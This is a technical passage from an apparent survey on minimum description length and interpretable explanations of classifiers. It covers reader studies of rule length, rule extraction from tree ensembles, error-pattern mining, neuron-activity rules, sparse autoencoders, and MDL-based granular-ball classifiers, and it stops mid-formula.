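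A description length covers every leaf, but someone with a single case reads only one path, so two rule lists with the same description length can require different numbers of checks per case. The MDL rule list for the zoo animals tests for a backbone first and reaches the 41 mammals last, so a reader who looks up all 101 animals checks an average of 3.0 conditions per animal. A list that began with "if it gives milk, it is a mammal" and then tested for backbone, breathing and feathers would sort the animals into the same five groups and take the same 141.5 bits, but the average would fall to 2.3 conditions.

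Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied several kinds of length separately. They showed participants sets of rules that a computer had supposedly learned about an alien's tastes in food or reactions to medicine. They used invented aliens so that nobody could answer from general knowledge. Participants used the rules to make a recommendation, check one, or decide whether a change in the alien's circumstances would make a difference. Lage and colleagues recruited 150 people for each of six experiments and analysed the results of 367 in total. Most of those excluded had failed the practice questions.

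They varied the number of lines (2, 5 or 10), the number of terms in each line's conclusion (2 or 5), the number of new concepts (1, 3 or 5) and how often each condition appeared (2 to 5 times). A new concept here is a combination of conditions that several lines use. The table gives the estimated effect of each addition on the time people took to answer correctly and on how difficult they found the explanation, on a scale from 1 to 5:

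| Addition | Seconds, food | Seconds, medicine | Difficulty, food | Difficulty, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| One term in each conclusion | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| One new concept | 5.9 | 6.0 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| One more appearance of each condition | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

New concepts slowed people down most. The effects of lines and terms on time were statistically significant in only one of the two settings, and the effect of repeated conditions was significant in neither. Going from two lines to ten added only eight or nine seconds, probably because people could skip the lines that didn't apply. None of the additions had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues suspect this is because they asked people to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty showed up as extra time.

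### Bits and effort

Lage and colleagues also compared writing out a new concept in every line that used it with defining it once and then referring to it by name. Naming usually shortens a code. If a concept combines three of 32 features and two lines use it, writing it out twice takes 30 bits, while defining it once and naming it twice takes about 25. But participants were 8 seconds slower with named concepts in the food setting and 13 seconds slower in the medical one, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Lage and colleagues suggest that people may find one long line easier than two shorter ones in different places.

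A more precise threshold may add many bits to a description but hardly any effort for the reader. In the code for histogram trees, a cut three levels finer than the coarsest takes 6 extra bits, as many as it takes to name one of 64 features. An additional feature gives the reader one more thing to check, while comparing an income with 41,370 instead of 40,000 is still a single comparison. This is only a guess, since none of these experiments varied the precision of a threshold.

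The effort of reading a rule can also change when its description length doesn't. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) tested different layouts of the same rules, so the code lengths were the same in every layout. Lining up the same features across rules made people much faster, and replacing symbols with graphics made them somewhat faster, with no loss of accuracy.

How easily people remember something also depends on what they already know. Nine random letters take 42 bits, but CIAFBINSA is easy to remember for anyone who recognizes three American agencies in it. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeat the cartoonist Randall Munroe's joke about driving directions that tell you to take every left turn except onto prime-numbered highways and streets named after presidents. Such directions could be very short and still be nearly useless to a driver. In *Decisions beyond boundaries*, Glöckner and Betsch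 (2012) found that people sometimes decided faster with more information, if the added facts made the whole more coherent.

MDL allows any code fixed in advance, so a designer could give long codewords to whatever readers find difficult. But the total code length is also used to decide whether the data support a split. If a new concept took 20 extra bits because it slows readers down, the test could reject a split that the data clearly support, and nobody could tell from the total whether the reason was reading difficulty or weak evidence. It seems better to measure reading effort separately.

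### Finding an explanation plausible

Fürnkranz and colleagues call one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. A rule that always predicts the most common class is perfectly comprehensible, but few people would accept it as an explanation.

To see whether shorter rules are more plausible, they took pairs of rules from two rule-learning programs. Each pair had one short and one long rule that covered a similar number of cases. Participants on a crowdsourcing site said which rule they found more plausible and how strongly they preferred it, without learning how often either rule was right. Fürnkranz and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between the difference in length and the preference. A positive value means that people tended to prefer the longer rule:

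| Subject of the rules | Pairs | Judgments | Correlation | Correlation after a check on "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | not reported |
| Quality of living in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | not reported |
| Poisonous and edible mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

People did not significantly prefer shorter rules on any of the four subjects, and on two of them they preferred longer ones.

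Part of this preference may come from people misreading "and". "He invited friends and colleagues" doesn't mean that every guest was both. Someone who reads "and" this way in a rule will think that each further condition adds cases, when it removes them. Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a new group, who first had to answer questions that depend on the logical meaning of "and". Many more people failed this entrance quiz than the original one (44% instead of 13% for the mushrooms). Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but not for mushrooms.

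The mushroom data also suggest why a longer rule can be more convincing. One program's first rule is that a mushroom with a foul smell is poisonous, which is true of all 2,160 mushrooms it covers. The other program's first rule requires a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring and a silky stalk, and is true of all 2,192 mushrooms it covers. The four additional features take about 18 bits to name and do little to separate the classes, but they describe the mushroom more fully.

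Familiarity with the subject also seems to matter. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 1993 study in which medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules because the rules were too short. They also describe a 2011 study in which students found larger models easier to understand for employment data but smaller ones easier for contact lenses, a subject the students probably knew less about.

These results don't justify preferring longer rules when explaining a black box, because the participants judged how believable a rule sounded, and a surrogate can sound believable while disagreeing with the classifier. To make a short rule more convincing, one can list other typical features beside it without changing the rule itself. Fürnkranz and colleagues report that medical experts found rules more plausible with such "supporting factors".

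### Catching a model's mistakes

Someone who can predict a model's answers may still fail to notice the bad ones. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear regression. The regression used either two features, bathrooms and floor area, or eight. Some participants saw its weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only its predictions. The two-feature and eight-feature versions were almost equally accurate and made the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments. MDL would choose the two-feature version, because the other six weights take bits to state and save almost none.

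In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. They reported 0.25 points more confidence in the model, on a five-point scale, than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model, but they didn't follow it any more closely. The difference in confidence was no longer significant when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 people and lower apartment prices. For ordinary apartments, participants would on average have done better to copy the model's predictions than to adjust them.

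To test whether people catch a model's mistakes, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced. In both experiments, people who saw the model's weights corrected this price less than people who didn't. The number of features had no strong effect, so using a shorter model did not clearly help people correct its errors.

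This probably happened because people focused on the weights and overlooked the odd layout. In a third experiment, 1,000 people guessed every price before they saw the model, and showing them the weights no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. In a fourth, with 800 people, a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms also removed the disadvantage.

MDL counts both a rule and its exceptions in the description length, but a reader normally sees only the rule. Marking the exceptions, or warning that an input is unusual for its region, might help people as the message about the apartment did, although that experiment used a regression rather than a rule for a region.

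### Explanations chosen by MDL

There seems to be no experiment in which people used explanations selected by MDL. Lage and colleagues wrote their rules by hand, and Fürnkranz and colleagues took theirs from programs that used other criteria. Recent work bears on the question only indirectly. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) explains image classifiers with sets of concepts. Its standard for length comes from an earlier study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, in which participants were most accurate with at most eight concepts. Most of the 2026 explanations meet that limit, but this count is not a new test with readers. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026), two groups of 40 and 220 people did worse on problems with more complex rules. However, they had to discover the rules from examples,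 which is a different task from reading a given rule.

The experiments on reading also don't test the trade-off between length and accuracy that MDL is meant to settle. When MDL splits a region, the description gets longer but has fewer exceptions. In the experiments, Lage's rules described the imaginary computer perfectly whatever their length, and the two apartment models made nearly the same predictions, so extra length could only be a burden.

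In the earlier example, a single rule is wrong on 10 of 100 inputs and a pair of rules is wrong on 4. If the classifier has two possible answers and people apply the single rule correctly 99% of the time, they will predict the classifier's answer about 89% of the time. They will do better with the pair if they apply it correctly more than about 93% of the time, assuming that their mistakes are unrelated to which inputs the rules get wrong. Lage and colleagues found no measurable loss of accuracy between explanations of two lines and ten, so one additional rule would probably help these readers predict the classifier, though each answer would take about a second longer.

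## Describing the behaviour of a trained black-box classifier (2016–2026)

People can read rule lists and small trees directly. Many other classifiers are far too large for that, so an explanation has to describe the trained model through its predictions, errors or internal activations. The two-part code still applies, with one of these as the data to encode.

### Merging the regions of a tree ensemble

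A tree ensemble, such as a random forest, combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree divides the input space differently, so together they produce far more regions than any one tree. Hara and Hayashi (2016), in *Making Tree Ensembles Interpretable*, trained an ensemble on a simple pattern of four squares and found that it cut the space into 744 regions. They wanted to merge these into a few large regions that give nearly the same predictions as the ensemble.

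The method starts from a list of all L cuts in the ensemble. It represents each input as a string of L zeros and ones, which record whether the input lies above or below each cut. For each cut, a merged region has a probability that an input in the region lies above that cut. If the probability is 0 or 1, the whole region is on one side of the cut. If it is in between, the cut runs through the region and the reader can ignore it.

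In this version the user chose the number of regions, and the program fitted them to the ensemble's outputs. With four regions it recovered the four squares, and the test error was 0.02, compared with 0.01 for the ensemble. On data about the heating needs of buildings, the error was 20.19 with four regions, compared with 0.22 for the ensemble.

In a longer version of the paper, Hara and Hayashi use Bayesian model selection to choose the number of regions. The aim is to find the number that makes the data most probable on average over all values of the fitted numbers. That average is intractable, so they maximize an approximation. For C classes it is

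log-probability of the data − ω · Σ ln(N_k + 1), with ω = (L + C + 1)/2,

plus a term for uncertainty about which region each input belongs to. N_k is the number of inputs in region k. Each region has L + C + 1 fitted numbers, and each of these adds half the logarithm of the number of inputs in the region. This is the half-log rule behind BIC, applied region by region.

The program starts with ten regions and removes the ones that contribute too little. Each input has a weight for every region, which is the probability that it belongs there. At each step, the program multiplies the weights for region k by

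e^(−ω/(N_k + 1))

and rescales them to add up to one. With 17 cuts and two classes, ω is 10. The factor is then 0.98 for a region with 499 inputs and 0.14 for a region with 4. Unless the small region fits its inputs much better than the others do, it loses them step by step, and the program deletes it.

Hara and Hayashi tested this on six datasets, using random forests of 100 trees. Their method produced between 3 and 10 rules. Two earlier methods, inTrees and Node Harvest, mostly produced 30 to 100, and a third, BATrees, sometimes produced more than 100. InTrees and BATrees tended to have the lowest test errors. Hara and Hayashi's shorter rule sets had higher errors, but usually did better than a tree with only four leaves. For the heating data, their method produced four rules that depend only on a building's height and wall area, while BATrees used 66 rules.

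These errors count disagreements with the true values, not with the forest. The longer version also fits the regions to the training labels instead of the forest's outputs. A few rules could therefore be fairly accurate and still disagree with the forest on many inputs. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Model Interpretability in Bayesian Framework* (2019) makes this distinction explicit by comparing simple trees fitted to the training data with simple trees fitted to a larger reference model.

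The objective also encodes much more than labels. With 1,000 cuts, each input contributes 1,000 zeros and ones and a single label, so the regions depend mostly on where the inputs lie among the cuts. This problem arises whenever one code covers both positions and labels, but it is less serious here because the ensemble places its cuts where they help predict the labels. Hara and Hayashi also run the program from 20 random starting points and keep the result with the fewest training errors, which gives the labels some extra influence.

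### Words that accompany a classifier's errors

Someone who wants to repair a classifier may only need to know where it fails. In *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors*, Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues (2021) look for combinations of words that are much more common in the inputs a classifier gets wrong than in those it gets right, or the reverse. Their program, PREMISE, uses an encoding in which the receiver already knows which inputs were misclassified and the sender transmits the words.

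Suppose a classifier answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 wrong, and a certain word occurs in 100 of the questions. Identifying those 100 questions takes

log₂ C(1000,100) = 464.4 bits.

The sender can also list the occurrences separately for wrong and right answers. If 80 of them are among the wrong answers, this takes

log₂ C(300,80) + log₂ C(700,20) = 246.7 + 127.6 = 374.3 bits,

a saving of 90 bits. If only 30 are among the wrong answers, as one would expect by chance, the saving is 3.4 bits.

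To use separate lists, the model must include a pattern. The sender states the number of patterns, the number of parts in each pattern and the words in each part, and adds the NML excess for the two lists. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, a pattern of one word takes about 26 bits. The model therefore includes a pattern for the word that occurs 80 times among the wrong answers, but not for the word that occurs 30 times.

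For a single word, the saving is −log₂ of the probability that shuffling the "right" and "wrong" labels at random would give exactly the same counts. The saving would be the same if the sender transmitted the errors and the receiver already had the word.

They do matter for patterns with several words. Suppose "how" and "many" occur only together, in 100 questions, and the classifier gets 30 of these wrong. Listing the two words separately takes 929 bits, while listing them as one pattern takes 461, even though the pattern is unrelated to the errors. PREMISE therefore adds a pattern only if it shortens the total description and has a p-value below 0.01 in Fisher's exact test, meaning that a link at least this strong would arise less than 1% of the time if the pattern and the errors were unrelated. Of the candidates that pass both tests, it adds the one that saves the most bits, then searches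 again until nothing shortens the total. The bits saved still include those from words that merely occur together, so they are not a good measure of how strongly a pattern is linked to errors.

PREMISE recovered the known patterns in artificial data almost perfectly. Most of the other methods, including the rule-list learner CLASSY, did worse as the number of words grew or as errors became rarer.

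Hedderich and colleagues then applied PREMISE to Visual7W, a system that answers multiple-choice questions about images and is right 54% of the time. The patterns showed that it had trouble with counting, colors, positions and reading signs. For LXMERT, a newer system, PREMISE again found patterns about counting but none about colors or positions. Some patterns marked unusually good performance. For example, Visual7W did well on questions about who took a picture, probably because the answer is nearly always "photographer".

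PREMISE was also applied to a program that finds names in text. The program's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.93 on the dataset used to develop it and 0.61 on a more varied one. PREMISE described the errors on the second dataset with 190 patterns in a few hours. Anchors, which explains one prediction at a time, took several days and returned 4,100 patterns, many of them redundant or very specific. Some of PREMISE's patterns pointed to faults in the data instead of the classifier, such as Bible passages in which nobody had labeled the names.

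To check that the patterns were useful, Hedderich and colleagues took the 50 that saved the most bits and retrained the classifier on five sentences containing each pattern. Its F1 score rose to 0.67, compared with 0.62 after retraining on randomly chosen sentences. This is better evidence of usefulness than code length alone, since a pattern can save bits without helping anyone improve the classifier.

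### Inside a neural network

In *What's in the Box?*, Fischer, Oláh and Vreeken (2021) encode the activity of neurons. Their program, ExplaiNN, treats each neuron as active or inactive on a given input. It looks for rules of the form X → Y, meaning that the neurons in Y are usually active when those in X are. The program can start with the classes in the output layer and work backwards through the network, one layer at a time.

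Without any rules, the sender lists the inputs on which each neuron is active. With a rule X → Y, the sender first lists where X is active, then states in which of those cases Y is active too, and finally lists the activity that the rule leaves over. *Exploring the Inner Life of Neural Networks with Robust Rules*, a supplement to the paper, works through an example with four neurons and 100 inputs. Neuron A is active on 40 inputs, B on 35, C on 33 and D on 35. On 30 of the 40 inputs that activate A, both B and C are active as well:

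| Part of the message | No rule (bits) | With A → B and C (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Where A is active | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| Where the rule holds | – | 29.7 |
| Remaining activity of B | 89.8 | 26.2 |
| Remaining activity of C | 87.9 | 17.3 |
| Where D is active | 89.8 | 89.8 |
| The rule itself | – | 13.1 |
| NML excess for the four neurons | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Total | 375.9 | 284.4 |

ExplaiNN adds a rule, or merges two rules with similar left-hand sides, if doing so shortens the total description length. The left-hand side can require all of its neurons to be active, several of them, or only one. Rules about several classes must require only one, because the network gives each image a single class.

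Merging also involves choosing between one piece and several. In VGG-S, a network that classifies photographs, ExplaiNN linked some neurons to both huskies and malamutes, which are similar breeds, and others to only one of the two. For Great Danes it found three rules, which seem to correspond to dogs with different coats. A single picture of what the network associates with "Great Dane" mixed the three types and was hard to interpret.

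As with word patterns, a rule linking neurons that are often active together can save bits even if the network doesn't use the connection. Fischer and colleagues therefore tested each class's rules by setting the weights from the neurons in them to zero. Accuracy on the class fell much further than when they removed the same number of random weights, and in most cases it fell to zero. This is good evidence that the network relies on those neurons. The rule sets contain a few hundred to 3,000 rules, so in practice a reader has to look up the classes of interest.

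Researchers face a similar choice when they divide a network's activity into features. A sparse autoencoder represents each pattern of activity as a sum of a few features from a dictionary, and a larger dictionary tends to replace one feature with several narrower ones. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) choose the autoencoder with the shortest description among those that reproduce the activity within a set tolerance. Suppose two features are each active 10% of the time. Encoding them separately takes 0.94 bits per input. Replacing them with three features, one for each alone and one for both together, takes 0.95 bits if the original two are independent but 0.69 if they occur together 8% of the time, so the finer division shortens the description only in the second case. On handwritten digits, the shortest description used pen strokes as features rather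 than whole digits or tiny fragments. For one layer of the language model GPT-2, Ayonrinde and colleagues report that a typical autoencoder needs 1,405 bits per token (a word or part of one), compared with 5,376 for the raw activity, although the autoencoder loses some detail. Later work groups features into blocks, and *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) finds that blocks of two to four dimensions give the shortest descriptions of an image model's activity. *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (2025) treats the use of fewer dictionary entries as a sign of a shorter total description.

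### Dividing the input space without a code

Several current methods explain a model region by region but don't use description length to choose the regions. *REALM* (Cheng, Na and Li, 2026) describes MASALA as fitting a simple model in a neighbourhood that it adapts to each input. Using MDL to choose between a small neighbourhood and a larger one that contains it requires comparing two descriptions of all the data in the larger one, one that treats them as a single region and one that describes the small neighbourhood separately. Comparing the description length of the small neighbourhood with that of the larger one isn't enough, because the larger one contains more data to describe.

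*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) starts from a fault in two popular methods, Shapley values and LIME (which fits a linear model around one input). Both can give credit to features that the model does not use for the input being explained. Suppose a model uses only features 1 and 2 when feature 6 is negative, and only features 3 and 4 when it is positive. For an input with a negative feature 6, Shapley values generally still give some credit to features 3 and 4, because they average over cases in which feature 6 is positive. Amoukou and Brunel prove that such misplaced credit can occur even when the features are independent and the calculation is exact.

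R-LOCO measures how much worse the prediction for each input becomes without each feature. It then groups inputs for which the same features matter and reports the average importance within each group. Any clustering algorithm can form the groups, and a new input joins the group whose members are closest to it on average. Importance should vary little within a group, but it nearly always varies less in smaller groups, so this criterion alone doesn't determine when to stop dividing.

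A code would need extra bits to describe each group. With 10 features and 1,000 inputs, the averages for one more group take about 50 bits under the half-log rule. The boundary could take far more. If no simple rule separates two groups of 500, stating which group each input belongs to takes almost 1,000 bits, whereas a cut on one of the 10 features takes about 13. MDL would therefore strongly favor groups with simple boundaries. A reader would probably welcome simple boundaries, but favoring them could hide a real similarity between inputs that lie far apart.

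REALM uses the network's own structure. Many neural networks are piecewise linear, meaning they are linear functions of their input as long as the same neurons stay active. A deep network can have so many of these pieces that almost every input has its own. Cheng and colleagues therefore train a simpler network, with one wide hidden layer, to imitate the deep one. They cluster the simpler network's patterns of active neurons into K "regimes" and fit a linear model in each. A separate model, the explanatory gate, shows which features determine an input's regime. Performance was about the same when the gate itself assigned inputs to regimes.

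The clustering takes the number of regimes, K, as given. In an idealized setting, Cheng and colleagues show that more regimes can improve the approximation but may make it easier for a small change to move an input into another regime. MDL could choose K from the data. For a problem with two classes and 20 features, each additional regime needs 21 numbers for its linear model and another 21 for the gate. With 10,000 inputs, encoding these 42 numbers takes about 280 bits, so the regime would have to save at least 0.028 bits per input on average. Because the description length doesn't account for stability, MDL would accept a regime whose boundary passes through a dense group of similar inputs if the saving were large enough.

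Linear trees, which have a linear model in each leaf, come closer to MDL when they split a leaf only if the split lowers BIC. With 20 features and 1,000 inputs, a split adds 21 coefficients, or about 105 bits. BIC usually leaves out the bits needed to specify the cut. Identifying one of 20 features and one of 999 gaps between sorted values takes another 14 bits, which matter most when the leaf models are simple or there are many features to choose from.

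MDL would put the boundaries, fitted numbers and errors of all these methods on one scale. It requires a code for each kind of boundary and a probability model for the outputs, and the program has to refit the local models for every division it considers. The result would also depend on how many inputs the program uses, which the person explaining a black box chooses.

### The number of queries

Suppose a classifier approves 99% of the applicants in a region, with 98% approved in one half and all of them in the other. Using a separate approval rate for each half saves about 0.01 bits per query. Suppose also that stating the split takes 10 + log₂ N bits, where N is the number of queries and the second term identifies the cut. The verdict then depends on N:

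| Queries | Bits saved | Bits to state the split | Split? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 20 | no |
| 2,000 | 20 | 21 | no |
| 10,000 | 100 | 23 | yes |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 30 | yes |

The result of the MDL test changes at about 2,100 queries, although the classifier and the answer a reader would take from the explanation stay the same. "Approve" is the best single answer in both halves, and its fidelity is 99% with or without the split. Saying that a region "needs splitting" under MDL is therefore meaningful only for a stated number of queries.

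With true labels, the test's dependence on the sample size N is an advantage, because a small sample may not show whether a difference is real. With a black box, more queries can settle whether the difference exists, but description length doesn't measure whether it is large enough to mention. A surrogate is also misspecified by design, so more queries can keep turning up small differences that shorten the description enough to justify another region.

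Hara and Hayashi avoid very long descriptions by allowing at most ten regions, whatever the sample size. Hedderich and colleagues use existing datasets, so they don't choose the sample size freely, but a larger dataset could still justify more patterns. Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that the encoded activity takes more bits as the dataset grows, while the decoder takes a fixed number, so with enough data only the bits per token matter. Comparing bits per token works for autoencoders because a larger dictionary increases the bits needed to identify each active feature. Regions add no such bits per query, since the receiver can tell which region an input falls in. If the explainer ignored the bits needed to describe the model, it would accept any split that reduced the bits per query even slightly.

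One remedy is to fix N in advance and report it with the result. This sets the smallest difference that justifies a split. In the example, a split must save at least 0.020 bits per query at N = 1,000 but only 0.0023 at N = 10,000. The explainer can still use a million queries to measure the saving accurately, then apply the test as if there had been only 1,000. The 99% region would not be split, and chance would hardly affect the decision.

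N can be the number of queries in the whole input space or in each region. If there are 1,000 queries in total, a region with an eighth of them has 125, and a split there must save 0.14 bits per query. Rare kinds of input then get a separate description only if the classifier treats them very differently. With 1,000 queries in every region, the test is equally strict everywhere, but the explainer can keep splitting regions that contain almost no real inputs.

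Another remedy is to set a fidelity tolerance, so that the explainer chooses the shortest description that disagrees with the classifier on no more than, say, 2% of inputs. The 99% region meets this tolerance without a split at any N. At a tolerance of 0.5% the region would fail, but the proposed split wouldn't help, because both halves would still get the answer "approve". The explainer would have to find a split that isolates the refusals. A tolerance therefore favors splits that change an answer over those that only refine a rate.

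Even with a tolerance, more queries help because they make the estimate of the disagreement more precise. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 15,000 queries are enough to be 95% confident that the true disagreement of one description, chosen in advance, is at most one percentage point above the observed figure. The tolerance should also apply to each region separately, because a description that is wrong on half the inputs in a region that holds 4% of them can still meet an overall limit of 2%.

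Allowing some disagreement with the classifier makes comparisons between descriptions less fair than requiring an exact code. Galbrun notes that MDL methods compare only lossless codes, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a shorter description captures more structure or just leaves more out. Holding every candidate to the same limit bounds how much it can leave out, but a description with 1.9% disagreement can still beat a slightly longer one with 0.1%. The explainer could report both descriptions and let the reader decide whether the extra rule is worth including.

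The explainer can also put a weight on the model's description length. A fixed weight only delays the split. If every bit of the model counts ten times, the 99% region splits at about 25,000 queries instead of 2,100. The weight has to grow in proportion to N to keep the test's result roughly constant. A weight of N/1,000 gives almost the same results as fixing N at 1,000, except that the log₂ N term makes the test slightly stricter as N grows. The weighted total is no longer the length of any message about the queries, and someone still has to justify the 1,000. A limit on disagreement is easier to justify to a reader, who can judge what a 2% error would mean for the decision.

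## Granular balls: keep a region, halve it or set its boundary apart (2019–2026)

Most of the codes so far compare two options, leaving a region whole or cutting it. Two methods from May 2026, both by Zeqiang Xian, Caihui Liu and colleagues, add a third, which is to keep most of a region together and describe only its outlying or exposed points separately. Both methods use granular balls, which are groups of nearby data points summarized by a centre, a radius and, in classification, a class label. MDL-GBG builds balls for clustering, where the points have no labels, and MDL-GBC builds them for classification. Earlier granular-ball classifiers decided when to split a ball from its mixture of labels, without computing a code length.

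### Splitting until a ball is pure

Shuyin Xia and colleagues introduced granular-ball classifiers in 2019. *GBG++* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the original procedure, which starts with a single ball that holds the whole training set. A ball's centre c is the mean of its points, its radius r is their average distance from c, and its label is their most common class. Its purity is the share of its points that have this label. If the purity is below a threshold T, a clustering program divides the points, usually into two groups. Each group becomes a new ball, and the same test is applied to each. A new point x gets the label of the ball with the smallest ‖x − c‖ − r, which is the distance from x to the ball's surface.

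Unlike the leaves of a tree, balls can overlap and leave gaps, so a new input may fall inside two balls with different labels or inside none. Xia, Wang and colleagues acknowledge in *Granular-ball computing* (2023) that the balls do not cover all the data when the radius is the average distance from the centre, because some points lie outside their own ball. Other versions use the largest distance, which covers every point but makes the balls overlap more. *Algebraic, Topological, and Mereological Foundations of Existential Granules* (2023) objects that a ball cannot be partitioned exactly into smaller balls. The procedure can partition only the points.

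The threshold T causes a more practical problem when labels are noisy. If 10% of the labels in a dataset are wrong at random, a ball of 100 points in the middle of one class has a purity of about 0.90. With T = 0.95, the method keeps splitting the ball until the pieces are so small that some contain no wrong labels by luck. *A robust three-way classifier with shadowed granular-balls based on justifiable granularity* (2024) describes how noisy labels tend to produce more balls. Lowering T to 0.85 stops the needless splits, but it also hides any real pocket of another class that makes up less than 15% of a ball.

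In *An Efficient and Adaptive Granular-ball Generation Method in Classification Problem*, Xia, Dai and colleagues (2022) concede that a fixed threshold does not adapt to each dataset. Their experiments with the older method searched thresholds from 0.54 to 1. They propose a rule without a threshold, which splits a ball if the weighted purity of its children,

W = (number of points that belong to the majority class of their own child) / (number of points),

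is higher than the purity of the parent. They prove that W rises only if some child has a different label from its parent. The rule therefore counts mistakes, as Mehta and colleagues did when pruning trees, and rejects any cut that leaves the same majority answer on both sides.

The rule does not penalize extra balls. Suppose a ball has 100 points, 90 of them positive, and a cut isolates three points, two of them negative. The majority classes now account for 89 + 2 = 91 points, so W rises from 0.90 to 0.91 and the rule accepts the three-point ball, which may well be due to chance. Xia and colleagues also require that balls with different labels not overlap, which leads to still more splitting, and that no ball be less pure than the whole dataset.

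The general model in the 2023 overview does include a price for balls. Leaving out a term for deep learning, it minimizes

n / (number of points covered) + k

where k is the number of balls, and every ball must reach quality T. This resembles a model cost, but the two terms have no common unit. One more ball adds 1 to the total whether it has two features or 600, and whether the dataset has 50 points or 50,000. T still does most of the work, since it determines how far the splitting has to go.

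Tuning T still takes repeated manual effort and computing time, according to Lian, Xia and colleagues in *Adaptive k Nearest Neighbors Classifier via Granular Ball Computing* (August 2026). They instead control splitting with a Fisher criterion, an alternative to MDL that takes account of how the points are distributed as well as their labels.

Xia and colleagues call granular balls interpretable because each has a definite centre and radius. Xian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MDL-GBG*, point out that the centre and radius describe the final balls but don't explain why the program kept one region and divided another. To address this, they compare the lengths of several descriptions of the same points.

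### Three descriptions of an unlabelled region

MDL-GBG measures everything in nats. Its first candidate describes m points with d features as a single round Gaussian cloud, which has a centre and one variance σ² shared by all features:

L₁ = (md/2) · (1 + ln(2πσ²)) + ((d + 1)/2) · ln m

The first term is the code length of the data, which is the negative logarithm of the points' probability density under the best-fitting cloud. The second term applies the half-log rule to the d + 1 fitted numbers.

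The second candidate divides the n points of a ball into groups of m₁ and m₂:

L₂ = n · H(m₁/n, m₂/n) + L₁(group 1) + L₁(group 2), where H(p, q) = −p ln p − q ln q.

The term with H is the code length needed to state which group each point belongs to. To find a good division, the program orders the points along the direction in which they vary most and tries every cut that leaves enough points on each side. The minimum number of points per side depends on the size of the dataset and the number of features. For 40 points and one feature, it is three.

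The third candidate keeps a core and peels off the q points farthest from the centre, which Xian and colleagues call residuals:

L₃ = L₁(core) + q · ln V + ln n

V is the volume of a shell around the core. The shell extends from the core's radius to β times the radius of the whole ball or of the core, whichever is larger, with β = 2. Each residual adds ln V to the description length because it is treated as equally likely to lie anywhere in the shell. The last term encodes the number of residuals. The program tries every admissible q.

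Suppose a ball on a line contains 38 points centred on 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.05 and a radius of 0.1, and two stray points at 0.8. The strays raise the overall variance from 0.0025 to 0.01425. Keeping a single ball gives a description length of −24.6 nats. (Lengths can be negative here, as explained below.) The best cut gives −45.3, but it must group one ordinary point with the two strays to reach the minimum of three points. Setting only the strays apart gives −51.5, so the method chooses this third candidate.

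MDL-GBG first divides the dataset's n points into roughly √n balls by repeatedly bisecting the ball with the longest single-ball description. It then compares the three candidates for each ball in turn. If the single-ball description is shortest, the ball is stable and the program leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the program returns the two halves, or the core, to the queue for another comparison. It sets residuals aside until all the balls are stable.

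For each residual, the program then calculates how much L₁ would grow if the point joined each stable ball, and compares the smallest increase with ln V₀, where V₀ is the volume of the region that contains the whole dataset. If the 38 points above form a stable ball and the dataset runs from 0 to 1, adding one residual to the ball takes 22.7 nats and leaving it in the background takes ln 1 = 0, so it stays in the background.

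### One class at a time

Xian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Boundary-Aware Non-parametric Granular-Ball Classifier Based on Minimum Description Length*, apply the comparison to labelled data. Their classifier, MDL-GBC, scales every feature to between 0 and 1. It handles each class separately, starting with one ball that contains all of that class's training points and no others. Every ball therefore has a purity of 1 from the start, so purity cannot be used to decide when to stop splitting.

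The description length of a ball B with n points is

L(B) = L_data + L_sep + L_cls.

The data term fits a Gaussian with a separate variance v_j for each feature:

L_data = (n/2) · Σ_j [1 + ln(2πv_j)] + d · ln n

There are now 2d fitted numbers, d means and d variances, so the half-log rule gives d · ln n. The class term is L_cls = −ln π_c, where π_c is roughly the share of all training points that belong to class c. (The program adds one point to each class so that no share is zero.)

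The separation term brings in the other classes. Let r be the largest distance from the ball's centre to one of its points, and let δ(x) be the distance from x to the nearest point of any other class. The boundary risk of x is

ρ(x) = 1 / (1 + (δ(x)/r)²),

which is 1 if a point of another class lies exactly at x and approaches 0 when the other classes are many radii away. With ρ̄ for the average risk in the ball, the separation term is

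L_sep = −n · ln(1 − ρ̄) + n · ln(1 + ω), where ω = max(0, r − δ(centre)) / r.

Xian and colleagues call the first part the intrusion penalty and the second the margin penalty. The margin penalty is zero unless a point of another class lies inside the ball, less than r from the centre.

The three candidates are again one ball, two balls and a partial refinement:

- one ball: L(B)
- two balls: n · H + ln n + ln |D| + L(left) + L(right)
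- core and boundary: n · H + ln n + L(core) + L(boundary)

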